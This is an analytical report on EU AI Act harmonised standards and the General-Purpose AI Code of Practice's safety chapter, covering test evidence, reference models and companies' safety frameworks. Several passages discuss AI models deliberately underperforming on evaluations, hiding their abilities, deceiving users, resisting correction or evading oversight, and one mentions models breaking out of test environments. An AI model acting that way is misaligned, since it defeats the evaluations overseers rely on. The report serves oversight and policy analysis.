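The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 because it has a different objective and defines risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as the effect of uncertainty, which a firm usually judges against its own objectives. Draft EN 18286 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm includes interference with people's fundamental rights.

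If a bank's AI system wrongly rejects 200 creditworthy loan applicants a year, the bank loses a little business and might reasonably treat this as a small risk to its objectives, but the harm to the applicants could be serious. A bank following ISO/IEC 42001 could take full account of that harm, since the standard also calls for an assessment of effects on individuals and society. But the bank could also follow the standard and set priorities that would be hard to defend under the Act.

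An annex to the draft of EN 18286 matches the draft's clauses to those of the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, so firms that already use ISO/IEC 42001 can keep the procedures that overlap and add what is missing.

### The standards that firms are still waiting for

The standards most likely to call for product evidence are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May 2026. National versions of two other CEN-CENELEC drafts, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on logging and *prEN 18282* (2026) on cybersecurity, are dated July 2026.

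| Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Draft, not cited |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Draft, not cited |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Draft, not cited |
| Data quality and governance | In preparation, not cited |
| Accuracy and robustness | In preparation, not cited |

JTC 21 missed the original request's April 2025 deadline by a wide margin. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. A small group of experts would finish six delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its enquiry vote could be published without a second, formal vote. EN 18286, which was further along, still had a formal vote, which closed in June 2026 according to CEN's record.

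These measures leave drafting to a small group, which gives experts with different interests less chance to argue over the standards. Such debate is part of the reason people follow a consensus standard. But the committee had already spent years on the drafts, and firms could hardly plan around standards that weren't finished.

Lawmakers also postponed the Act's duties for most high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, ten weeks before the Commission cited EN 18286. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July, moved the start date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union gave the late preparation of standards as a reason for the change.

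The Commission first proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. The final law sets fixed dates instead. This is probably better, because a link would have given firms on the committee a reason to work slowly, but it means the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

EN 18286 took about 12 months from the October 2025 draft to citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard around May 2027, seven months before the duties start. Skipping the formal vote could save some time. But requirements for data or accuracy are likely to be harder to agree on than requirements for keeping records, so the other standards may be cited less than seven months before the duties start. The Commission could issue guidance where standards are missing, but guidance carries no presumption of conformity.

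### How the speed of standards compares with the speed of AI

AI models improved greatly while JTC 21 was working. When the research group Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its test of difficult mathematics, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The later score is on a revised version of the tier, but the revision hardly affects the comparison.

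The rise took 14 months, about a third of the 41 months between the Commission's first request and the first citation. If a committee had chosen that tier in July 2025 to distinguish the strongest models from weaker ones, and citation had then taken 41 months, firms would have started using it in December 2028, more than two years after it stopped being useful for that purpose.

Counting all 41 months against JTC 21 is a little unfair, because the Act became law only in mid-2024 and the Commission then changed its request. But even counting from mid-2024, the first citation took about 28 months, twice as long as FrontierMath's hardest tier lasted.

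The comparison also matters less for some high-risk systems than for others. When language models get better at mathematics, a credit-scoring model trained on a bank's own records doesn't change much. But if a firm builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model that the supplier replaces every few months, the tool's behaviour may change several times while a committee works on a single test.

This gives a committee good reason to write clauses about process. A clause that requires firms to justify their choice of test can remain useful for years, whereas one that names the test may soon be out of date. An outdated test of accuracy or robustness could also do more harm than the outdated editions of process standards that medical-device makers had to work with. But a process clause leaves firms free to choose an easy test.

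### General standards with limits set by each sector

Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, accept that one standard can't set meaningful limits for every use of AI. A rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose general standards that would set out the process, the families of tests and the form of the evidence, with a second layer of sector standards that would add the metrics, operating conditions and pass marks.

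For example, a general standard could describe how to test whether a system still works when its inputs differ from the training data. A hospital standard could then require a minimum detection rate in that test, and a railway standard could set a different one. Firms and laboratories would use the same methods and tools in both sectors, which would make results easier to compare.

Even the general layer is difficult, because many AI systems give different answers to the same question, so a laboratory that repeats a firm's test won't get exactly the same result. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want reproducibility to mean that the measured properties stay stable under controlled changes in conditions. Firms would report confidence intervals, and laboratories would report how much their results differed between runs.

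Some arithmetic shows how much variation a standard would have to allow. Suppose a system's true error rate p is 8%, and two laboratories each test it on n cases of their own. In about 95% of such comparisons, their results will differ by no more than:

1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 1,000 cases each, the expected difference between two laboratories is about 2.4 percentage points. One could easily measure 7% and the other 9% without either making a mistake. If the limit were 8%, the product would pass in one laboratory and fail in the other. With 10,000 cases each, the expected difference shrinks to about 0.75 points, but the test costs far more. A standard that sets a limit without setting the number of cases would therefore be nearly useless for a product near the limit.

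Bisconti and Galisai also suggest that a standard could require firms to use a library of simulated threats and refresh it periodically, which would keep the tests current without changing the requirement. Where nobody knows the right limit, they suggest that firms could release a system in stages and watch for early signs of harm. Firms would decide in advance which changes trigger a new evaluation, much as the FDA's change plans require for medical AI.

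This plan is sensible and probably the best way to combine slow standards with fast-changing tests. Its weakness is the second layer, because each sector would need its own committee, data and agreement on limits, and the EU has only just cited its first general standard. Until those exist, firms would have the process obligations without the pass marks, and the two hiring firms in the earlier example could both still comply. Sectors such as medicine and transport have a head start because they already have specialist regulators, which hiring and education mostly lack.

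### Whether private bodies should make these choices

Setting a pass mark is partly a judgement about whom to protect and what to give up to protect them. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to leaving such judgements to private standards bodies. They expected these bodies to do much of the real rule-making, while consumer groups would lack the resources to take part fully and the European Parliament would have no binding veto.

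Even a technical-looking requirement for fairness involves a choice of this kind. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. The software selects 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, whichever group they belong to:

| | Qualified people selected | Unqualified people selected | Total selected |
|---|---|---|---|
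| Group A | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45 |
| Group B | 24 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 31 |

The software treats equally qualified people the same, but it selects 45% of group A and 31% of group B. To select 45 of group B's 100 applicants, it would have to add 14 people. Even if it added all six remaining qualified applicants, the other eight would be unqualified. An unqualified person in group B would then have about a 21% chance of selection, compared with 10% in group A. The original software would fail a standard that requires equal selection rates and pass one that requires equal error rates. Engineers can calculate both measures, but they can't determine from engineering alone which one the law should require.

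The Commission mainly answers that it checks each standard before citing it, and that the Parliament and member states can object afterwards. It also points to who takes part in JTC 21, where more than half of the experts in a 2025 survey came from civil society, public authorities or universities, or described themselves as independent. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for quality and risk management. The consumer group ANEC helped write EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

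The survey doesn't settle the matter, because the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert and can't tell whether an "independent" expert works for a large AI company. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, wants consultants to disclose which clients they represent. The number of experts from each group is also a poor measure of influence, because a company can pay someone to attend every meeting and a charity often can't afford to.

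Standards committees need people who have built high-risk AI systems, and most of those people work in industry. Without them, a committee could easily write tests that nobody can run.

### What the EU's courts have decided

The Court of Justice has made harmonised standards more like ordinary law in two cases unrelated to AI. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued its supplier over crushed stone that swelled and damaged a youth centre in Dublin. The contract referred to an Irish standard based on a harmonised one. The Court held that it could interpret the harmonised standard because, once cited in the EU's Official Journal, the standard formed part of EU law. It relied partly on the Commission's role in starting, monitoring and approving the standard's development.

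*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) began when two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards bodies hold the copyright and sell the documents. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, which the European Commission (2024) now acknowledges in its own decisions on standards. So if a firm claims to have followed EN 18286, a rejected job applicant or a journalist can ask to read it.

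The rulings don't give the public access to the drafting process. The Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so drafts and minutes can stay confidential. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might extend to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. People can therefore read the test a committee chose but may not be able to find out who argued for a stricter one.

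The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry in November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman described the Commission's review as meaningful but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

The legal status of harmonised standards also affects how quickly they can be updated. After *James Elliott*, the Commission gave its officials more detailed guidance on checking standards and began to publish references in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. It has said it wants to avoid legal challenges. That is a good reason to check standards carefully, but every check makes it slower to replace an old test. A fast, informal committee could keep up with AI more easily, but giving its work this much legal force would be harder to justify.

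### Standards and innovation in uncertain markets

There is some evidence on whether standards or direct regulation would interfere less with new methods. Blind, Petersen and Riillo (2017), in *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets*, used a large survey of German firms to study innovation efficiency, roughly how much innovation a firm achieves for what it spends. The effect depended on how uncertain the market was:

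| Market | Formal standards | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | Lower efficiency | Higher efficiency |
| High uncertainty | Higher efficiency | Lower efficiency |

Their explanation is that regulators know too little about a fast-changing market to write good rules, while the firms that write standards know more. In a settled market, regulators can catch up, and established firms have more opportunity to shape standards in ways that burden their rivals.

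AI is an uncertain market, so the result supports the EU's decision to keep technical detail out of the Act. It also suggests that the Commission should be reluctant to write common specifications. But the German firms mostly dealt with standards and regulation separately, and a harmonised standard has features of both. Industry experts help write it, yet a firm that departs from it may face more paperwork or assessment by a notified body. As a standard gains legal weight, it may take on some of the drawbacks of regulation.

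The study also measured innovation in general, and a firm could become more efficient at developing products while its safety tests stayed the same or got worse. Researchers could learn more by using the technical files prepared for December 2027 to compare how providers test accuracy before and after the Commission cites a standard for it. Those files are mostly confidential, so only the authorities could make that comparison at present.

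## What evidence the EU code of practice asks of general-purpose AI developers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI providers started in August 2025, before harmonised standards were ready, so the EU used a code of practice instead. According to *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), thirteen independent experts led the drafting and more than 1,000 participants contributed over eleven months. The Code came out on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

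That chapter calls for much more product evidence than EN 18286 does, including test results and samples of the model's output. However, it sets no pass marks. Each provider chooses its own tests and decides how much risk is acceptable, so the quality of the evidence depends heavily on those choices.

### What the Code does for a provider in law

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act let providers rely on a code of practice to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found the Code adequate for this purpose.

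The European Commission (2025) explains in its July 2025 guidelines that only harmonised standards, not the Code, give a presumption of conformity, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agrees. The Code's own objectives, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces, add that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) overstate the Code's legal effect when they write that following it gives a presumption of conformity.

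The difference could matter if a provider followed the Code's whole safety chapter but its tests missed a danger. The provider would have a good argument that it complied with the law, but the AI Office would not have to assume that it did. If the provider had instead followed a cited standard, the AI Office would have to show that the model broke the law.

Signing still has practical benefits. For signatories, the Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, and it may count their efforts in their favour when it sets a fine. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a reduction could save a large company a lot of money.

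### Who signed and what the others have to show

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies that probably have no model with systemic risk. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed.

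xAI signed only the safety chapter. It therefore has to use "alternative adequate means" to show that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta has to do this for every duty that applies to it.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider that does not follow the Code has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that these providers may receive more requests for information and for access to test their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

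A gap analysis makes the Code a benchmark even for companies that rejected it, much as FAA staff checked proposals for small aeroplanes against the old Part 23. Soder and Prović expected the extra scrutiny to make the Code the practical choice for most providers. But a non-signatory can release a model without the AI Office's approval, so departing from the Code is less risky than departing from an accepted route in aviation, where a rejected method can delay the product.

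### One model's path through the safety chapter

The full text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Suppose a provider is about to release a model that is very good at writing and running computer code. At least two weeks before release, it must have approved a Safety and Security Framework, a document that sets out how it manages systemic risks across all its models. For the new model, the provider then has to:

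1. Identify the systemic risks. Every provider has to cover four of them: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.
2. Write scenarios for each risk. One might describe a small criminal group that uses the model to break into hospital networks.
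3. Gather evidence. This includes outside information, such as incident databases and interviews with experts, and evaluations of the model. For the hospital scenario, testers might have the model attack a simulated network 100 times.
4. Work out how the harm could come about and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate".
5. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If not, the provider has to add safeguards or restrict the release, and then repeat the assessment.
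6. Send the AI Office a Model Report that explains the decision.

The provider decides whether a risk is acceptable using tiers it has defined in its Framework. For example, a model might fall in a high-risk tier if it can break into the simulated network in at least 20% of attempts. A model that succeeds in 12 of 100 attempts has a measured rate below this threshold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 20%, so the true rate could be close to 20%.

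The provider must include a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty, but the chapter only requires the margin to be "appropriate". Another provider could set the threshold at 50%, and the chapter contains no figure that the AI Office could cite to dispute that. CSET notes that providers at least have to set their criteria in advance, which makes it harder to relax them just before a release. A provider can still revise a tier, but it must record why and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

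The Model Report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and include the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and describe how testers ran and scored each evaluation. The provider must send the report to the AI Office by the time the model is released, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the provider sends an interim version with its main reasons.

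The provider must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These let the AI Office look for problems that a score would hide, though five is a small number. If a model deliberately underperformed in 10% of its test runs, five random runs would have only a 41% chance of including one of them:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

Raising that chance to 95% would take 29 samples. The AI Office can ask for more than five, but it may not know that it should if the first five look normal.

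### How providers have to test their models

Appendix 3 requires evaluations in the full assessment to have internal validity, which means that the results are accurate for the test itself. A test with too few questions, or one whose answers were in the training data, would fail. Evaluations must also have external validity, which means that the results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. They must also be reproducible, so that other researchers can check them.

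Testers also have to try hard to bring out what the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. In the invented example, the model broke into the network in 12% of attempts. Suppose it succeeded in 26% with better tools and some extra training. If the criminal group in the scenario could build those tools, the provider would have to test with tools at least as good, and the model would then be in the high-risk tier. Providers must also reduce the chance that a model hides its abilities during a test.

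A provider that relies on safeguards to make a risk acceptable has to test them under attack. Testers might try to trick the model into helping with a cyberattack, or retrain it so that it stops refusing. Boeing's simulator tests of pilots were not this realistic.

Evaluation teams need relevant expertise, enough computing power and suitable access, which can include a version of the model with few or no safeguards. They also need enough time, and the chapter gives 20 business days as an example that is appropriate for most risks and methods. This figure is not a minimum, but it is useful because a company rushing to release a model might otherwise give testers a few days.

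Providers must also have outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. One covers models that count as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model. The other applies when a provider has searched early but failed to appoint qualified evaluators. The provider must then explain this in the Model Report and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A public call open for 20 business days can count as part of the search.

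The exception for providers that search for a qualified external evaluator and find none is reasonable while few organisations can do the testing, but it could be abused. A provider might offer unattractive terms, receive no suitable applications and go ahead without outside testing. How often that happens will depend partly on how strictly the AI Office interprets "qualified". The European Commission has published a workshop report on the subject, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

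### What keeps the test methods open

The chapter requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods for evaluations, elicitation, risk modelling and risk estimation, but it does not name a particular benchmark, apparently to avoid locking providers into specific tests. When a test becomes too easy to distinguish between models, providers should therefore move to a better one without waiting for an amendment to the Code. They can use a less advanced method only if it conclusively rules out the risk. For example, a simple test might be enough for a model that cannot write working code at all.

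Evaluations must also include open-ended testing, in which people look for behaviour nobody has predicted, because fixed tests find only the problems their designers thought of.

The code's rules on updates go further than anything comparable in the aviation or medical cases. A provider must update its Model Report if it has good reason to think that its safety justification no longer holds, such as a major improvement in evaluation methods. By contrast, the FDA's change plans tie a firm to the test it named at the start, and some aviation firms can still begin new projects under DO-178B. Under the code, providers must also reassess their Frameworks at least once a year and update the Model Reports of their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

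The documentation requirements are also fairly neutral between old and new methods. Providers must record why they chose a method, whether it is common practice, state of the art or more innovative. In most of the earlier cases, only firms that departed from the accepted method had to explain their choice.

A recital adds that alternative methods deserve recognition if they achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, and that other providers should consider adopting them. But recitals only guide how people interpret the commitments, and the chapter has no procedure for recognising a new method or telling other providers about it.

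The text is much more specific about security and company organisation. Appendix 4 lists measures such as multi-factor authentication and strong encryption for model weights, and a provider that omits one must justify its alternative. Providers that divide responsibility for risk as the chapter describes, with a board committee to oversee it and a senior manager to monitor it, are presumed to have met the measure on allocating responsibility. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) added a detailed checklist.

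A compliance team can get a clearer answer about who should sit on a risk committee than about how to test for biological misuse. This is understandable because companies have had risk committees for decades, but it could draw effort towards the process evidence that is easiest to get right.

The Code's chairs recommended reviewing the text regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and guidance from the AI Office between reviews. The Commission's adequacy opinion also leaves room for changes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined general-purpose artificial intelligence code of practice*. A benchmark can become useless within two years, but this matters less here because the Code doesn't name any benchmarks.

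### Who decides what is state of the art

The code's glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as best. It defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Providers therefore collectively set the lower standard, while no specific party is responsible for identifying the higher one.

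In practice, the provider makes the initial choice of evaluation. To find out whether its model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, for example, it could ask the model a set of virology questions or run a study comparing how far people get with and without the model's help. The chapter mentions both. The study is probably better evidence, but it takes much longer and costs more. A provider might argue that its question set is state of the art for a quick assessment, and the AI Office would need considerable expertise to show otherwise.

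The chairs doubted that the Office had enough staff for such work. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and called for a separate team to follow developments at the frontier, because no one was assigned to do this at the time.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access to models and documents will not be enough, because providers also decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Outsiders could then see, for example, that one company stopped testing after two weeks and another after six, though somebody would still have to judge whether two weeks was enough.

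*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that providers' biological evaluations are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. These differences already make oversight harder. Keeping methods open under the Code means giving up some comparability.

Unlike anyone else, the AI Office receives Model Reports from all the signatories that have to submit them. If one company develops a much better test for cyberattacks, the Office can ask the others why they still use a weaker one. But it has to protect trade secrets, so it may not be able to tell them what the better test is. The Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that could agree on common methods, although its members would then be helping to define the standard that applies to them.

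Outsiders will see much less, because providers have to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticised this limit, and members of the European Parliament complained that late changes to the Code had reduced public transparency and weakened risk assessment (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Independent researchers often find the flaws in a test, but they can't do so if they don't know how the company ran it.

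### Models that count as similarly safe

A provider can avoid some duties by showing that its model is no more dangerous than an earlier one, called a safe reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, describes this as a broad clause that helps keep the Code focused on frontier models. The Code's chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the safety chapter. But the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Soder and Prović estimated that about 33 models were already above that threshold in July 2025, and the chairs cited estimates that there would be hundreds within a few years.

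A new model counts as similarly safe for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause that harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk.
- There are no known differences that could materially increase the risk, and no other good reason to think that it is higher.

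The provider then does not need outside evaluators for that risk, before release or in later monitoring. If the model is similarly safe for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates. It does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe model. But it still has to assess the risk, send the AI Office a Model Report and justify the comparison in it.

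The rule resembles the FDA's comparison with a predicate device, but it differs in several important ways.

| | 510(k) for medical devices | Similarly safe AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier product | Often another company's | Usually the provider's own, because the provider needs detailed knowledge of it |
| What the comparison brings | Permission to sell | Exemption from some duties |
| More capable products | Can qualify | Generally can't qualify |
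| If the earlier product turns out to be unsafe | The new device normally keeps its clearance | The provider has six months to act |

The limit on capability makes the AI rule safer because a company's strongest new model will normally be more capable than its older ones, so it can't use the exemption from outside testing. A smaller, cheaper version of a fully assessed model often can, and requiring outside tests for it too would usually add little.

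A more worrying similarity is that a model can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as it was on the market before the Code's publication and there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as models already on the EU market, so all three could qualify. This resembles the use of pre-1976 medical devices as predicates, but the damage should be smaller because the reference also limits how capable the new model can be, and the strongest models are now much more capable than those of mid-2025.

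### Whether reference models can form a chain

If similarly safe models could serve as references, small differences might add up, as they can in a chain of predicate devices. The chapter lets providers disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Suppose the original reference model solves 40% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. If each new model scored one percentage point more than its predecessor and became the reference for the next, the tenth new model would solve 50%.

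The text seems to prevent this, though not explicitly. A model released after July 2025 can become a reference only if it has completed the full risk assessment, and the chapter describes similarly safe models as having skipped or reduced parts of that assessment. On the most natural reading, then, a model released under the exemption hasn't completed the full assessment and can't be the reference for another. Developers would have to compare all the later models with the original, and the one that scored 50% would clearly fail.

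A provider could argue that its model completed every part of the process that applied to it. The AI Office could close this gap with one sentence of guidance. Until it does, the best protection is the requirement that the provider justify the reference model's status in the Model Report, where an official could notice a chain of reference models.

A longer series is possible if the provider fully assesses a model in the middle, which can then serve as a new reference. This is much less dangerous because the provider has tested that model directly and with outside evaluators. The model plays a role similar to a De Novo decision in a chain of medical devices.

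Even a single comparison can mislead. If two models each solve about 40% of 200 tasks, chance alone could easily produce a difference of several points. Treating the two results as independent, a provider that wanted to be 95% confident that its new model was no more capable would need it to score lower by about:

1.645 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.08, or 8 points

With 2,000 tasks, the gap would shrink to about 2.5 points. The chapter requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for such uncertainty but also accepts scores that are equal within a negligible margin of error. A provider could satisfy the second provision while paying little attention to the safety margin.

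Benchmarks also stop being useful when both models score close to 100%, since a much more capable model would then look the same as the reference. The requirement to use state-of-the-art benchmarks should prevent this if providers take it seriously. A harder problem is that benchmarks measure a model's capabilities rather than its tendencies. A model weaker than the reference could be more inclined to deceive its users or resist correction. The provider has to consider any such differences it knows of, but it may never discover them if it runs only light tests.

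If a reference model loses its status, for instance because researchers discover a new way it can help with attacks, a provider that relied on it has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. This improves on the medical system, but a model with the same weakness could stay on the market for those six months without outside testing, and its provider might replace it before the deadline. The duty to update a Model Report when its safety justification fails should lead to faster action in serious cases.

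### Whether the Code raises the floor or fixes early choices

Much of the chapter came from the companies it now covers. Soder and Prović explain that the Framework mirrors the safety policies that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had already written, with additions such as risk thresholds set in advance. Stelling and colleagues (2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most measures, they found relevant passages in documents from at least five companies.

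CSET, however, judged that the chapter went far beyond current practice. It cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological terrorism. These findings are compatible because every measure could have a precedent at some company without any company doing them all. For example, five companies might test for biological misuse while a different five use outside evaluators. A written policy also does not prove that the company followed it.

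The Code should therefore raise standards at companies with weak practices, which would have to test for all four specified risks, give evaluators proper access and explain in writing why they went ahead. AI Frontiers' guest commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) likewise argued that the Code gives developers a powerful incentive to adopt safer practices. The Code also gives the leading companies a reason to keep running costly tests when a competitor releases a model first, because a policy that an authority checks is much harder to drop than a voluntary one.

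Smaller providers can also copy from a free template for a Framework under the Code, published by METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The template includes example wording and a section on similarly safe models, though METR cautions that it does not necessarily consider the template ideal. Using it could save a new provider weeks of work, but if many companies copy it, the example wording may become standard simply because it was available first.

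Capability tiers are the clearest example of an early choice written into the Code. Leading developers had built their own policies around capability thresholds, and the Code made that approach a requirement. For each of the four specified risks, providers must define tiers by what a model can do. They may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk, but they may replace capability tiers with other criteria only for risks outside those four.

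This was a sensible choice in 2025 because capabilities are easier to measure than tendencies, and if a model can't carry out a cyberattack, it doesn't matter whether it would be willing to. But this argument is much weaker once most leading models have the dangerous ability. The decision to release them then depends on two things that a capability tier reveals little about: how well the safeguards work and, for loss of control, whether the model would try to evade oversight when it could.

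The requirement would not stop a provider from collecting better evidence. The provider could define its tiers, note that the model has passed most of them and base its decision mainly on tests of safeguards and behaviour. An outdated rule might then lead to little more than some unnecessary testing. The greater danger is that a company with limited time would perfect its capability tests, because the Code requires tiers based on them, and do only the minimum on everything else.

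## What AI developers have produced under the code

Providers send their Model Reports to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders can't check most of the evidence the Code calls for. They can read the safety frameworks that companies publish, some reports on particular models, and accounts of incidents in which models broke out of their test environments in 2026. These documents suggest that the Code has made companies list more risks, but they show much less sign of new tests. Some of the best new evidence came from voluntary policies or outside investigators.

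### Two frameworks at each company

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one framework for legal compliance and another for their own policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is meant to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of several AI laws. In the EU, it serves as the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires. In California, it meets a similar duty under SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers the most capable AI models. OpenAI (2026) still treats its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

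Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that can go beyond the law or differ from it.

The table shows the risks in each framework. OpenAI's voluntary categories come from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), and Anthropic's lists come from a summary that Anthropic updated in July 2026.

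| Company | Legal framework | Voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated AI research |

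The frameworks in each pair work in much the same way. They set levels of capability and require stronger safeguards for models that reach higher levels. In OpenAI's framework for the Code, the upper two tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons closely follow the "High" and "Critical" thresholds in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. A test that OpenAI already ran for its own policy can therefore also serve as evidence under the Code.

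The legal frameworks cover more kinds of misuse than the voluntary ones, but the voluntary ones include practices that no law requires. For example, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months under its voluntary policy.

Google's main public document is its voluntary Frontier Safety Framework. The September 2025 version covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Google DeepMind was the only one of twelve developers to cover all four risk areas they looked for.

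Mistral, a smaller company that signed the Code, had not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues checked, although it had promised one at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. It may have sent one to the AI Office without publishing it, since the Code doesn't always require a public summary.

The published wording is often noncommittal, even where the Code is firm. The Code requires outside evaluators, with two exceptions, but OpenAI's legal framework says only that the company "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators. The full Framework that the AI Office receives could be stricter. The voluntary policies are just as noncommittal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as using external tests "as appropriate", and OpenAI as using them "when available and feasible".

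SB 53 may encourage this kind of wording. Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. A company that promises outside tests for every model could be fined for skipping one, a risk it avoids by saying only that it "may" use them. The law therefore gives companies a reason to put their more ambitious plans in a voluntary document.

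### What happened to harmful manipulation

OpenAI tested for this risk before the Code existed. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. For GPT-4o, released in 2024, OpenAI compared the model's political articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The AI content was no more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI rated the risk as medium.

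In April 2025, three months before the Code came out, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks. It planned to rely instead on its usage rules and misuse investigations. The Code then required every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess harmful manipulation, and OpenAI included that risk in its 2026 legal framework.

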